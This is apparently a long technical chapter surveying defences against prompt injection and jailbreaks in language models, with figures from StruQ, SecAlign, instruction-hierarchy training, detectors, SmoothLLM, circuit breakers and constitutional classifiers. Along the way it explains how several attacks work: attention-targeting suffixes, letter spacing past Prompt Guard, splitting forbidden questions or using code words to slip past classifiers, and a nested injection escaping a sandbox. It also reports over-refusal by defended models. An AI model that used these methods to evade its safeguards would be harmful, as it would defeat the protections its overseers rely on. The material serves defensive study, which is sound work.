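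The two models start out identical, so both fractions equal 1, their logarithms equal 0, and the loss is −log ½, or about 0.69. Suppose training leaves the log-probability of the wanted answer unchanged and lowers that of the unwanted one by 20. The expression in the brackets becomes 2 and the loss falls to about 0.13. Lowering it by another 30 brings the loss to about 0.007. Because further reductions lower the loss by less and less, the pressure to continue weakens, and the comparison with the frozen copy discourages unnecessary changes to the model.

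In Llama-7B, StruQ lowered the average log-probability of the unwanted answers to about −140, and SecAlign lowered it to about −300 without affecting that of the wanted answers.

On two models that their makers had already trained to follow instructions, the strongest attack tried on each gave these results:

| Model | Undefended | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 89% | 27% | 1% |
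| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 97% | 45% | 8% |

The handwritten attacks never worked against SecAlign. Across five models, optimised attacks usually succeeded less than 10% of the time, although the researchers had trained the models only on simple injections. Utility, as measured by AlpacaEval, did not fall. Training also took little compute by the standards of the field, since it adjusted fewer than 0.5% of the weights and needed four graphics processors.

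The attack tests behind this apparent breakthrough again used the instruction to print "Hacked" and counted an attack as successful only if the answer began with that word. A model might learn to resist such an abrupt change of subject but remain vulnerable to an injected instruction closer to its task.

### An attack on the model's attention

Pandya, Labunets and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, broke both defences with a new white-box attack in *May I have your Attention?* (2025). They observed that a model would follow the attacker's instruction if that instruction were the only text in the context window, so they searched for extra tokens that make the model ignore everything else.

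They could measure this because a language model assigns a weight to each earlier token when it computes the next one. It does so in many parallel components called attention heads, and in each head the weights add up to 1. If J is the set of positions that the attacker's instruction occupies, the loss for one head is

1 − (sum of the weights on the tokens in J)

An attack called ASTRA gives each attention head a loss equal to the share of its attention that falls outside the attacker's instruction, so a head that gives the instruction 30% of its attention has a loss of 0.7. ASTRA adds up these losses, giving more weight to the heads that most affect the attacker's chosen output and ignoring the least influential 75%. It first lowers this total with a search like GCG's, then runs ordinary GCG from the best result.

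Pandya and colleagues found that GCG by itself was a poor test of these defences. When they replaced its gradient-guided suggestions with random ones, the search did about equally well on average. A low success rate for GCG may therefore have reflected a weak search as much as a secure model.

They attacked the SecAlign models in 40 test cases, with different numbers of extra tokens:

| Extra tokens | Llama-3, GCG | Llama-3, ASTRA | Mistral, GCG | Mistral, ASTRA |
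|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.5% | 20% | 32.5% | 75% |
| 25 | 32.5% | 57.5% | 57.5% | 77.5% |
| 30 | 35% | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| 35 | 45% | 72.5% | 70% | 82.5% |

SecAlign's developers had allowed the attacker 20 tokens. With that limit, the new attack was highly effective against Mistral but succeeded in only a fifth of the cases on Llama-3. The often-quoted 57% for Llama-3 required 25 tokens. Allowing the extra five is a small concession, because someone who sends Maria an email can make it as long as they like. Each rate is based on only 40 cases, so it could easily be off by 15 percentage points.

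Even plain GCG with 20 tokens succeeded in 32.5% of cases on Mistral, where the SecAlign paper had reported at most 1% for any attack. Different random starting points may explain part of the gap. Pandya's team found that the starting point considerably affects the outcome of a single run, and recommended that testers vary it.

StruQ did worse. GCG alone broke 28 of the 40 cases on Mistral and 23 of the 40 on Llama-3. ASTRA then broke 10 of the remaining 12 on Mistral and 8 of the remaining 17 on Llama-3, for totals of 38 and 31.

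To run ASTRA as tested, an attacker needs the model's weights and the full text of the context window. Few outsiders have both for a commercial assistant, though anyone can download the weights of an open model. The tests also still used a fixed word as the target. Stealing data that the attacker has not seen would require a different target, which the team left to later work.

### Lost utility

A second group, Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025), criticised the tests of these defences in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*. They objected to the use of a single injected instruction and to the measure of utility. That measure, AlpacaEval, had compared the defended and undefended models separately with an old OpenAI model. Both usually beat it, so the comparison may hide a difference between the two.

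Jia and colleagues compared the defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct directly with the original. A version that performed as well as the original would have won about half the comparisons. StruQ's version won 21.6% and SecAlign's won 36.4%.

The team also measured how well the models did tasks with known answers. One set covered seven language tasks, such as detecting spam and correcting grammar, and the other consisted of multiple-choice questions from a general knowledge test called MMLU. In the attacks, the injected instruction was another task from the same kind of set, and the score shows how well the model did the attacker's task. Each cell gives the result for the language tasks and then for MMLU:

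| Version of Llama-3 | Ordinary work | Handwritten attack | GCG | GCG adapted to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.65 / 0.45 | 0.52 / 0.46 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| StruQ | 0.54 / 0.35 | 0.03 / 0.10 | 0.80 / 0.88 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| SecAlign | 0.48 / 0.34 | 0.06 / 0.14 | 0.24 / 0.72 | 0.46 / 0.88 |

The front end deletes reserved tokens, so the adapted attack used the ordinary tokens whose internal representations were closest to them.

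The loss of utility is the more damaging result for a company choosing a defence. SecAlign's version lost about a quarter of the original's score on both sets, and in a support chatbot that loss would affect every request, including the great majority that contain no attack.

The figures for attacks need more caution. The GCG columns are based on only 50 language cases and 25 MMLU cases. Some of the low scores for handwritten attacks on MMLU may be due to chance, because a model that ignores the injection and gets its own question wrong can still pick the attacker's letter, but this could not produce scores of 0.72 or 0.88. Both defences blocked most handwritten attacks, the kind researchers have found on web pages, but often failed against an attacker with access to the weights.

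Meta's larger successor to SecAlign is an open model with 70 billion parameters. Its developers, Chen and colleagues, report that it resists injections better than existing industry products, especially when it works as an agent. The 2025 attacks were on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so their results do not establish how well the successor would resist them.

### OpenAI's instruction hierarchy

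StruQ and SecAlign divide text into two kinds, instructions and data. An assistant like Maria's handles more than two kinds, because her messages should count as instructions unless they conflict with the developer's rules. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained a model to give system messages the highest priority, followed by user messages, the model's own earlier output, and finally the output of tools, which includes web pages and emails.

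A lower-ranked instruction is "aligned" if it fits the higher-ranked ones and "misaligned" if it does not. If the system message sets up a car sales chatbot, a request to speak Spanish is aligned, and the model should comply. An order to sell a car for one dollar, like the one given to the Chevrolet dealer's chatbot, is misaligned. The model should ignore it and carry on, or refuse if there is nothing else useful it can do.

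OpenAI's researchers produced training examples in two ways:

- For aligned instructions, they used "context synthesis". A model writes a request with several parts, such as a 20-line poem in Spanish, and splits it into a request for a poem, one for Spanish and one for 20 lines. The researchers place these parts at different levels and train the model to answer as if the whole request had been in the system message.
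- For misaligned instructions, they used "context ignorance". They train the model to give the answer it would have given if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction.

Tasks such as translation needed a variation on this method. If the developer asks for a translation, the model should translate any orders in the text rather than follow them. To get the right answers for training, the researchers explicitly warned a model not to follow instructions in the text. They discarded the cases in which the injection worked anyway and trained on the rest without the warning. For web browsing, they trained a second model to write injections and rewarded it when an injection succeeded.

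The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo this way and compared it with a version that had similar training but no hierarchy examples. Robustness rose by up to 63%, with the largest gain in protecting the system prompt. It rose by up to 34% on kinds of attack they had deliberately left out of training, including jailbreaks and attempts to extract passwords. Training worked much better than describing the hierarchy in a system message.

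The model also began refusing too many harmless requests on two of the tests for over-refusal. One test consisted of innocent questions about the system prompt, and the other of permitted requests worded like jailbreaks. The researchers had designed both to be difficult and did not expect ordinary users to notice a change.

Wallace and colleagues were stricter with tools, treating every instruction in a tool's output as misaligned. This protects Maria from the printing firm's email, but it would also teach the assistant to ignore Tom's request even after Maria has said to do whatever he asks. They listed this as something to refine, and they expected that powerful attacks would still succeed.

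OpenAI used the hierarchy in GPT-4o mini, a small model it released in 2024, and outside tests of that model gave very different results. SecAlign put the legitimate instruction in the user's message and the injection in a tool's output, and an attack that told the model to ignore its previous instructions succeeded in 1% of cases. Jia and colleagues used a handwritten attack that combined several tricks, and GPT-4o mini scored 0.68 and 0.75 on the attacker's tasks in their two sets, while also doing its ordinary tasks well. The attacks and tasks differed between the two studies, and the result also depends on where a tester puts the text, because a hierarchy cannot help if the instruction and the injection arrive in the same role. The 1% result is therefore poor evidence that GPT-4o mini was safe.

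### IH-Challenge

OpenAI returned to the problem in March 2026. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, published a set of training tasks for a hierarchy that now had four levels: system, developer, user and tool. They define the right behaviour as a process of narrowing down. Let B₀ be the set of all possible answers, and Cᵢ the answers that the instructions at level i permit. Working from the top:

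Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if some answer satisfies both, and otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

If the system message requires valid JSON (a structured data format) and the user asks for the word "kiwi" to be included, the model should produce JSON containing "kiwi". If the user instead asks for plain prose, no answer can satisfy both instructions, so the model should ignore the user's request.

Training a model on such conflicts had proved difficult. The model may fail because a task is hard, and such a failure doesn't show how it handles authority. A second model that grades the answers can make mistakes, and training then rewards answers that exploit them. The model can also learn that refusing everything is safe. Guo and colleagues therefore chose easy tasks, such as keeping a PIN secret or avoiding a certain word, and had a short program check each answer. They also included harmless tasks that looked forbidden,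 and counted refusals of these as failures.

Another model generated the attacks. It wrote a message, tested it on the model in training and revised it based on the result. As the model in training improved, the attacker had to find messages that were harder to resist. StruQ and SecAlign, by contrast, used only injections prepared before training began.

The team trained GPT-5-Mini in this way and compared it with the original:

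| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness over 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| OpenAI's fixed set of prompt injections against agents | 44% | 100% |
| CyberSecEval 2, a public test that includes prompt injection | 88% | 91% |
| Tasks on which human attackers succeeded | 36.2% | 11.7% |
| Share of chat answers preferred to those of an older model, o1 | 71% | 66% |

The best evidence comes from the human attackers. OpenAI hired 127 people and let them revise their attacks as they went. It usually offered a $510 bounty for each combination of system and task type, which the successful attackers shared. The attackers averaged 52 attempts per task on the trained model, compared with 33 on the original, but succeeded much less often. When a second copy of the model checked the answers, their success rate fell further, to 7.1%.

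The perfect score on the fixed set of attacks is less impressive because those attacks could not adapt to the trained model. The researchers also trained an attacking model against the trained model, and the attacker's success rate kept rising as it learned.

Most of the 16 tests concern conflicts between a user and the system or developer, so the average shows more about direct injection than about hostile emails. OpenAI's web page on the dataset lists the results for ordinary work under the heading "No capability regressions", but they include two small drops, the one in preferred chat answers and another in a user preference score, from 0.46 to 0.40. Leaving out the harmless tasks that looked forbidden led to a much larger drop, from 0.77 to 0.61, in a score for helpfulness on safety-related requests.

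### Users against tools

In July 2026, the security company HiddenLayer tested separately whether models follow the system message over the user and whether they follow the user over text from a tool (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026, *IH-Benchmark*). It found that a model can do well on the first test and much worse on the second.

*IH-Benchmark and the Instruction Hierarchy Gap*, a blog post for users of OpenAI's Codex, gives the averages for the 37 models tested:

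| Conflict | Closed models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| System message against user | 88.6% | 80.5% |
| User against tool | 75.1% | 59.1% |

The best models scored close to 100% overall, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 98.2% and GPT-5.4 at 97.5%. Other models were much less consistent. According to the post, one version of Grok 4.20 obeyed the system message over the user in 97.6% of cases, but followed the user over a tool in only 27.1% of the coding cases. A developer who had tested that model only with hostile users would have greatly overestimated how safe it was to let it read other people's code.

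Models resisted obviously destructive instructions better than subtle ones. They ignored 88 to 97% of injected orders to do things like close all of a company's support tickets or make purchases without permission. When the injected instruction was only to add a false detail or a disclaimer to the answer, they resisted about half the time. For Maria, an email that changes a delivery date in a summary may be more dangerous than one with an instruction to hand over all her files.

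The 59.1% is an average over the benchmark's own test cases and over models of very different quality. The post's conclusion that four in ten injections through tools succeed against open-weight models is therefore too strong as a claim about real attacks. The gap between the two rows is more informative than either figure alone.

A high score for obeying the system message can also be misleading. If the developer asks for a short answer and the user for a long one, a model may give a short answer because it usually does. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues controlled for this by also putting both instructions in the same role and seeing which one the model followed. Of the eight models they tested, some gave extra weight to the system message, while for some it made little difference. Others followed an instruction in the system message less often than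 the comparison predicted.

### Text with the wrong label

All versions of the hierarchy depend on the application to label each piece of text correctly. Ye and colleagues had shown that a model may misread a correct label when the text imitates another role. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, August 2026) found that the software around six coding agents could mislabel text from a tool as a user's message when it passed work from one agent to another. The model then obeys an outsider because it respects the hierarchy, so better training in the hierarchy would not help. The makers of the agents have to fix this by recording where each piece of text came from and keeping that record with the text whenever it is copied.

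Correct labels may still be too coarse. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that a fixed set of fewer than five levels cannot represent all the sources an agent deals with. In Maria's assistant, the project plan, Tom's email and the printing firm's email all arrive as tool output and so have the same rank. Maria would probably want the assistant to trust the company's own plan over a supplier's claim about it, and Tom over a stranger, but a single level for tool output cannot express that difference.

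## Detecting attacks and stopping harmful answers

StruQ, SecAlign and the instruction hierarchy all rely on the model under attack to handle suspicious text. A developer can also run a separate classifier beside the model. An input classifier checks a message or document before it reaches the model, and an output classifier checks the answer before it reaches a user or tool. The application blocks anything that scores above a threshold. This works with any model, including one whose weights the developer cannot access.

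Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023, is a 7-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned to label a conversation as safe or unsafe and to name the category of harm, such as criminal planning. The categories are listed in its prompt, so a developer can edit the policy without retraining the model. Llama Guard checks both questions and answers for harmful subjects, which many prompt injections do not contain.

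Prompt Guard, which Meta added in July 2024, looks for attacks by labelling text as benign, an injection or a jailbreak. It is small enough that running it on every document takes little compute. Meta advised developers to apply the injection label only to material from third parties, since users are supposed to give instructions. Within days, a researcher at the security company Robust Intelligence found that Prompt Guard missed most attacks if the attacker put spaces between the letters.

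Microsoft announced Prompt Shields in March 2024 for customers of its Azure cloud, with one detector for users' messages and another for documents. Customers cannot inspect the classifier. In *Evaluating the Efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions*, Palit and Woods (2025) had to rely on press releases to find out what it was meant to detect.

### One hundred bad documents in a million

Suppose a detector scans one million documents, of which 100 contain a prompt injection. It catches 99% of the malicious documents and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It raises 99 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real.

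If t is the share of attacks the detector catches, f the share of harmless documents it flags and b the share of documents that are malicious (the base rate), then the share of alarms that are real is

t·b / (t·b + f·(1 − b))

Because b is tiny, f matters far more than t. A perfect detection rate would add one true alarm to the 99. Lowering the false positive rate has a much larger effect:

| Harmless documents flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
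|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 91% |

A developer can get the results in the lower rows by raising the threshold, but the detector then misses more attacks. If the application blocks every flagged document at the 1% rate, employees lose access to 9,999 legitimate ones. If a person instead spends a minute checking each alarm, the review takes 168 hours. A reviewer who has dismissed a hundred false alarms in a row may well dismiss a real one too.

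The assumed base rate may be too high. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on about eight web pages in a million. On a million such pages, the same detector would raise 10,000 false alarms for eight real attacks. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem at Cisco, a network company that sells such filters. Real traffic contains few attacks, so Cisco has to run its models at very low false positive rates, which reduces the number of attacks they detect.

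### An independent test of seven filters

Palit and Woods looked for filtering products around August 2024 and found 13, nine of them proprietary. They could test only seven because most vendors did not give them access. Their benchmark had 379 attacks and 121 harmless prompts, written for four imaginary applications, such as a personal finance chatbot. They ran it once with the prompts alone and once with the application's system prompt before each one.

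| Filter | Attacks caught, alone / with system prompt | Harmless prompts flagged | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | 50% / 71% | 6% / 14% | 0.07 / 0.31 |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 36% / 48% | 7% / 7% | 0.35 / 0.35 |
| Calypso AI Moderator | 30% / 32% | 8% / 10% | 0.25 / 0.25 |
| LLM Guard (open source) | 60% / 56% | 12% / 36% | 1.59 / 1.60 |
| Vigil (open source) | 52% / 42% | 9% / 4% | 2.94 / 2.64 |
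| Rebuff (open source) | 84% / timed out | 68% / timed out | 29.33 / timed out |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, asked to classify | 94% / 99% | 44% / 86% | 0.35 / 0.75 |

The seventh product, LangKit, has two scanners that each caught fewer than half of the attacks. GPT-3.5 Turbo, used only as a baseline, caught nearly every attack because it labelled most prompts malicious. It still had the highest accuracy (the share of all prompts labelled correctly) in both runs. Accuracy is a poor measure here because 75.8% of the prompts were attacks, so a program that flagged every prompt would have scored 75.8%, more than any of the seven products.

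If Prompt Shield's results with the system prompt held for the million documents, it would catch 48 of the 100 attacks and raise about 74,000 false alarms. The false-alarm estimate is too high because Palit and Woods worded 30 of the harmless prompts like attacks. On an older public collection with 399 harmless prompts, Prompt Shield flagged none of them and caught 39% of the attacks. But a few hundred harmless prompts are too few to establish a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000. A filter that wrongly flags 0.7% of harmless text could plausibly flag none of the 399, yet it would raise 7,000 false alarms in a million documents.

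The results also depended on the type of attack. With the system prompt included, Lakera Guard caught every prompt from a generator that mostly produced jailbreaks, and Prompt Shield caught 88% of them. Another generator wrote indirect injections, requests to visit outside websites and deliberately misspelled commands. Lakera Guard caught only 17% of those and Prompt Shield caught 12%. Both groups of prompts were small, but the gap between them is large. The percentages describe the products as they were when Palit and Woods collected them, and vendors have had two years to improve them since.

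### SmoothLLM

In October 2023 Alexander Robey, Eric Wong, Hamed Hassani and George Pappas proposed a defence that needs no trained detector. SmoothLLM exploits a weakness of the suffixes that GCG produces, which is that they work only if nearly every character is right. The algorithm has four steps:

1. The program makes N copies of the user's prompt.
2. In each copy, it changes a fixed percentage of the characters, chosen at random.
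3. The model answers every copy, and the program checks whether each answer is a refusal.
4. The program takes a majority vote and returns one of the answers on the winning side.

SmoothLLM changes a few characters in a prompt. A harmful request stays readable, so the model can still recognise and refuse it, but the changes break up the tokens of an optimised suffix, such as one produced by GCG, and the suffix stops working. Robey and colleagues reported that SmoothLLM reduced GCG's success rate to below 1% on several popular models.

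The vote explains both the strength of the method and its main limit. Let α be the probability that the random changes disable the attack in one copy. If the copies are independent and N is odd, the defence holds with probability

P = Σ C(N, k) · αᵏ · (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (N + 1)/2 to N

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k copies out of N. For a brittle suffix with α = 0.8, eleven copies raise the chance of stopping the attack from 80% to 98.8%. A persuasive request in ordinary English survives a few typing errors, so its α might be 0.3. Eleven copies then reduce the chance of stopping it from 30% to about 8%. The vote amplifies whatever usually happens to a single copy, which for fluent text means that the attack works.

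Researchers often used SmoothLLM as a comparison in 2024, and JailbreakBench, a public set of jailbreak tests, included it among its standard defences. In those tests, SmoothLLM again made GCG succeed far less often but had much less effect on fluent or handwritten jailbreaks. The defence also takes much more computation, because the model must answer eleven copies of every request, including harmless ones. The random errors it adds can spoil ordinary work too, for instance when a prompt contains program code or an account number. It would do little for Maria, since an assistant that obeys an injected email usually produces no refusals to count.

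### Circuit breakers

In June 2024, Andy Zou and colleagues, several of whom had designed GCG, proposed a more ambitious defence called "circuit breakers", after the switch that cuts off a faulty electrical circuit. They argued that defenders cannot list every possible attack, but that every successful attack ends with the model producing a harmful answer. They therefore trained the model so that its internal state would prevent it from completing such an answer.

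When a model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow with a direction and a length. Let r₀(x) be these arrows in a frozen copy of the original model and r(x) the arrows in the model during training. The training uses a set of harmful requests and answers, x_h, and a set of ordinary conversations, x_b. It has two loss terms:

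L_reroute = max(0, cos(r₀(x_h), r(x_h)))

L_retain = ‖r₀(x_b) − r(x_b)‖

The cosine is 1 when two arrows point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. At the start the two models are identical, so L_reroute is 1 and L_retain is 0. Training turns the arrows for harmful text away from their original direction until they reach a right angle, where L_reroute is 0 and stops turning them. L_retain penalises any change in the arrows for ordinary conversations, because training could otherwise reduce L_reroute by scrambling the model's handling of all text.

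The total loss is c₁·L_reroute + c₂·L_retain, and the weights change over the T steps of training:

c₁ = α(1 − t/2T) and c₂ = α·t/2T

The constant α sets the overall strength. At step 0, only the term that turns the harmful arrows away has any weight. By the last step, the two terms have equal weight.

If someone jailbreaks the resulting model, it may begin to comply, but the text soon turns into nonsense or stops. The average success rate across a range of attacks fell from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral-7B-Instruct and from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Scores on tests of ordinary ability fell by less than 1%. The training had not included some of these kinds of attack, which supports the idea of targeting the answer instead of the attack.

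The averages come from automated attacks. Human attackers who spread their requests over many turns were later much more successful. The method also requires access to the model's weights and examples of the harm it should stop. It is suited to stopping instructions for making weapons, which look harmful in any context, but not injected requests that would be legitimate if the user had made them.

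### Training a filter on a jailbreak somebody has just found

In November 2024 Alwin Peng, Julian Michael, Henry Sleight, Ethan Perez and Mrinank Sharma proposed accepting that some jailbreaks will succeed and reducing how long they keep working. In their method, rapid response, when the provider notices a new jailbreak, a language model writes many variants of it by applying the same trick to other harmful requests. The provider then trains an input classifier on the variants, which can take hours, whereas retraining the main model would take far longer.

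Of the several ways tested to use the variants, further training of Llama Guard 2 worked best. Given one example of each jailbreak strategy, the trained classifier reduced the success rate of those strategies by a factor of more than 240, and that of modified versions absent from its training by a factor of more than 15. The smaller reduction for modified versions is a reason for caution, since an attacker whose jailbreak stops working will try a modified version next.

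The approach also depends on the provider noticing the jailbreak. The provider can train on a jailbreak that an attacker publishes, but an attacker who keeps one private may go on using it. Even a fast response comes too late for the first victims, which is a minor problem if the chatbot was only rude but a serious one if it helped someone make a biological weapon.

Cisco follows a similar procedure with an even faster first step. According to Swanda and colleagues, a program collects new research papers and security reports every night and scores them by the type of attack, the models affected, the credibility of the source and the ease of use. An analyst then writes a signature, a rule that matches wording typical of the attack, and tests it on stored prompts to see whether it would block legitimate ones. Cisco can release the signature without retraining anything. Meanwhile, its software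 generates examples of the attack for the next version of the classifier. Because a retrained classifier may block things the previous version allowed, Cisco first runs it on customers' traffic without letting it block anything.

### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Peng, Perez and Sharma also worked on a system that prepares for jailbreaks before anyone reports them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, began with a "constitution", a list of rules in plain language about what the classifier should allow and block. For chemical weapons, the rules allow explanations of high-school chemistry and block help with purifying restricted chemicals. The team turned the rules into training data as follows:

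1. A model without refusal training writes requests and answers for every category, both permitted and forbidden.
2. Software translates and paraphrases them and wraps them in known jailbreaks.
3. A model reads descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and invents new attacks.
4. The team adds a large collection of harmless text from contractors, so that the classifier learns not to block ordinary requests.

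The third step resembles the variants in rapid response. If a new threat appears, the team can change the rules and generate new data without waiting for examples from real attackers.

The system has an input classifier and an output classifier. The output classifier has to work while the user is already reading the answer, so after every token it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. For an answer of T tokens, with y = 1 if it is harmful and y = 0 if not, training minimises

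L = λ·L_next + Σ BCE(y, p(y = 1 | first t tokens)), summed over t from 1 to T

BCE (binary cross-entropy) is large when the classifier is confidently wrong. L_next is the usual loss for predicting the next token, weighted by λ, and is included to keep the classifier from overfitting the training examples. If the classifier's estimate passes a threshold, the application cuts off the answer.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The team estimated that they spent more than 3,000 hours trying, but nobody obtained all ten answers with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. A software error made one report look like a success by letting through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had raised an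 alarm.

The prototype refused too many harmless requests for practical use. A later version blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts that were not in its training data, compared with 14% for the model alone. It refused an additional 0.38% of real users' requests and raised the cost of running the model by 23.7%. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that participants in a bug bounty still found one universal jailbreak.

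### A cheaper version

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways attackers got past the first version of the classifiers. Some split a forbidden question into pieces, scattered them through a harmless text, such as a long program, and had the model reassemble the question. Others had the model answer in code words, which looked harmless to the output classifier because it did not see the question. Both methods make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but only 32.3% and 49% under two attacks of this kind.

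The researchers replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the question and answer together. It recognised the code words more easily but cost 50% more than the old pair. To save money, they put a cheaper classifier in front, which passes suspicious exchanges to the expensive one instead of blocking them. Its false alarms therefore use some computing time but do not affect users.

In the final version, the low-compute classifier is a linear probe, which reuses numbers the main model has already computed. If ψ is the list of these numbers for the current token, the probe's estimate is σ(Wᵀψ + b), where training sets the weights W and the constant b, and σ converts the result into a probability. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs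 about 8 billion operations per token.

A simple probe makes too many mistakes, partly because each training label applies to a whole exchange. If two answers start with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to describe a weapon, ordinary training would push the probe's estimated probability of harm for that paragraph towards one half. The team therefore gave most weight in the loss to the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word cannot stop an answer.

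When the probe's score is high enough, which happened for about 5.5% of traffic, the external classifier also reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. The researchers compared four systems:

| System | Computing cost (old pair = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found / attempts | Requests refused in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old pair of classifiers | 100 | 13 / 695,000 | 0.073% |
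| One classifier for question and answer | 150 | 2 / 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then expensive one | 27.8 | 5 / 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then external classifier | 3.5 | 1 / 198,000 | 0.050% |

The reduction in computing costs is the clearest result. The improvement in security is less certain because testers found so few serious jailbreaks, and because the team changed the questions, rewards and protected model between some of the tests. At the old system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced between three and four serious jailbreaks on average, with about a 12% chance of no more than one. Experts working outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the third system, with considerable effort and automated tools.

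Cunningham and colleagues contrast the final design's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. But the older design refused only 0.073% when they reran it, so the final design accounts for little of that fall. It also refused slightly more than the two systems before it. A rate of 0.05% is still very good compared with the example of the million documents. Even if all 500 blocked exchanges in a million were false alarms, there would be a twentieth as many as with the detector in that example.

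A determined attacker could still get past the defences in 2026. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested an automated method of disguising requests on three Claude models, using 25 harmful biology requests. Between 92% and 100% of the disguised requests got past Anthropic's latest classifier, and the models lost less than 5% of their ability.

### Safety margins on Claude Fable 5

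The false alarm rate also depends on how much risk the provider accepts. Claude Fable 5 is much more capable in biology and computer security than the models in those tests, so Anthropic set its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin". A jailbreak that only slightly misleads the classifier then exposes material inside the margin but not the dangerous material beyond it.

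The same announcement describes a case of rapid response. The US government issued its June 2026 order after Amazon researchers reported that they had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic found that several weaker models could do the same, but still trained a new classifier. The classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests in routine coding. The nearly three weeks before Fable 5 returned included negotiations and government testing, so they don't show how long the training took.

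Fable 5 initially blocked almost everything in biology. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* judged the model's filters "almost certainly stricter" than those of any other leading model. When a classifier raises an alarm, a less capable model answers instead, so a false alarm gives the user a worse answer rather than none. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company rewrote the constitution with more detailed exceptions, retrained the classifier and reduced these substitutions by about 85%. Questions about symptoms or laboratory results now usually reach Fable 5, but professional work in virology or drug development still does not unless the user's organisation has special access.

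Anthropic kept a wide margin for computer security in Fable 5.1, released in September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, but more than the less capable Opus 5. It also reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. The current version, Fable 5.2, is the same model as Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic offers only to approved organisations. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company can offer Fable to everyone because of the biology and security safeguards.

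Anthropic has also tried to find jailbreaks before outsiders do. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal method that could break the chemical and biological weapons classifiers at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists the goal as completed in October, after a comparison with bounties that ran from April to September. The method could supply rapid response with examples that no attacker has published, but Anthropic judged the result itself.

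### Traffic that the filters miss

A classifier, however well trained, protects only the traffic that passes through it. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, that Anthropic had left its biological weapons classifiers off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months.

Anthropic now also checks conversations after Claude has answered. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe software that adds a short instruction after each response, asking Claude to assess the conversation. Claude reports whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, whether it refused, and how urgently a person should review the conversation. The check takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation. It also covers kinds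 of misuse for which nobody has written a classifier, and since June Anthropic has used it to find large-scale misuse that its other methods had missed.

On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. At that rate, a million harmless conversations produce 10,000 false alarms, so reviewers depend on the priority score to decide what to read. Outsiders cannot check these figures because, as *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* points out, researchers have no access to the leading companies' monitoring systems. The 78% measures agreement with another Anthropic classifier, so harmful conversations that both missed do not count as errors.

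## Limiting what a hijacked model can do

Training and filters make a model less likely to obey an attacker, but some attacks still succeed, and Maria's employer can plan for them. If her assistant has no way to send files outside the company, an email that takes over the model cannot make it send any. Ordinary software can enforce limits like this without relying on the model.

Practitioners were already giving this advice in 2024. In August, Harang told the Black Hat security conference that a language model should always sit within its own security boundary. He described an application that wrote Python code to analyse a table. A guardrail checked that each question was on topic, and the application ran the code in a restricted version of Python. His colleague Kai Greshake wrote a nested injection that got past the guardrail, made the model write malicious code and escaped the restrictions.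 The immediate remedy was to block the release. For the longer term, Harang recommended running such code in a temporary sandbox without network access, where an intruder would have about 30 seconds and could not send anything out.

Harang also warned against relying on a filter to protect a secret. In his example, an application refused to discuss a confidential project but answered normally when a user guessed a wrong name, so a user could tell from a refusal that the guess was right. He advised developers to keep such data away from the model.

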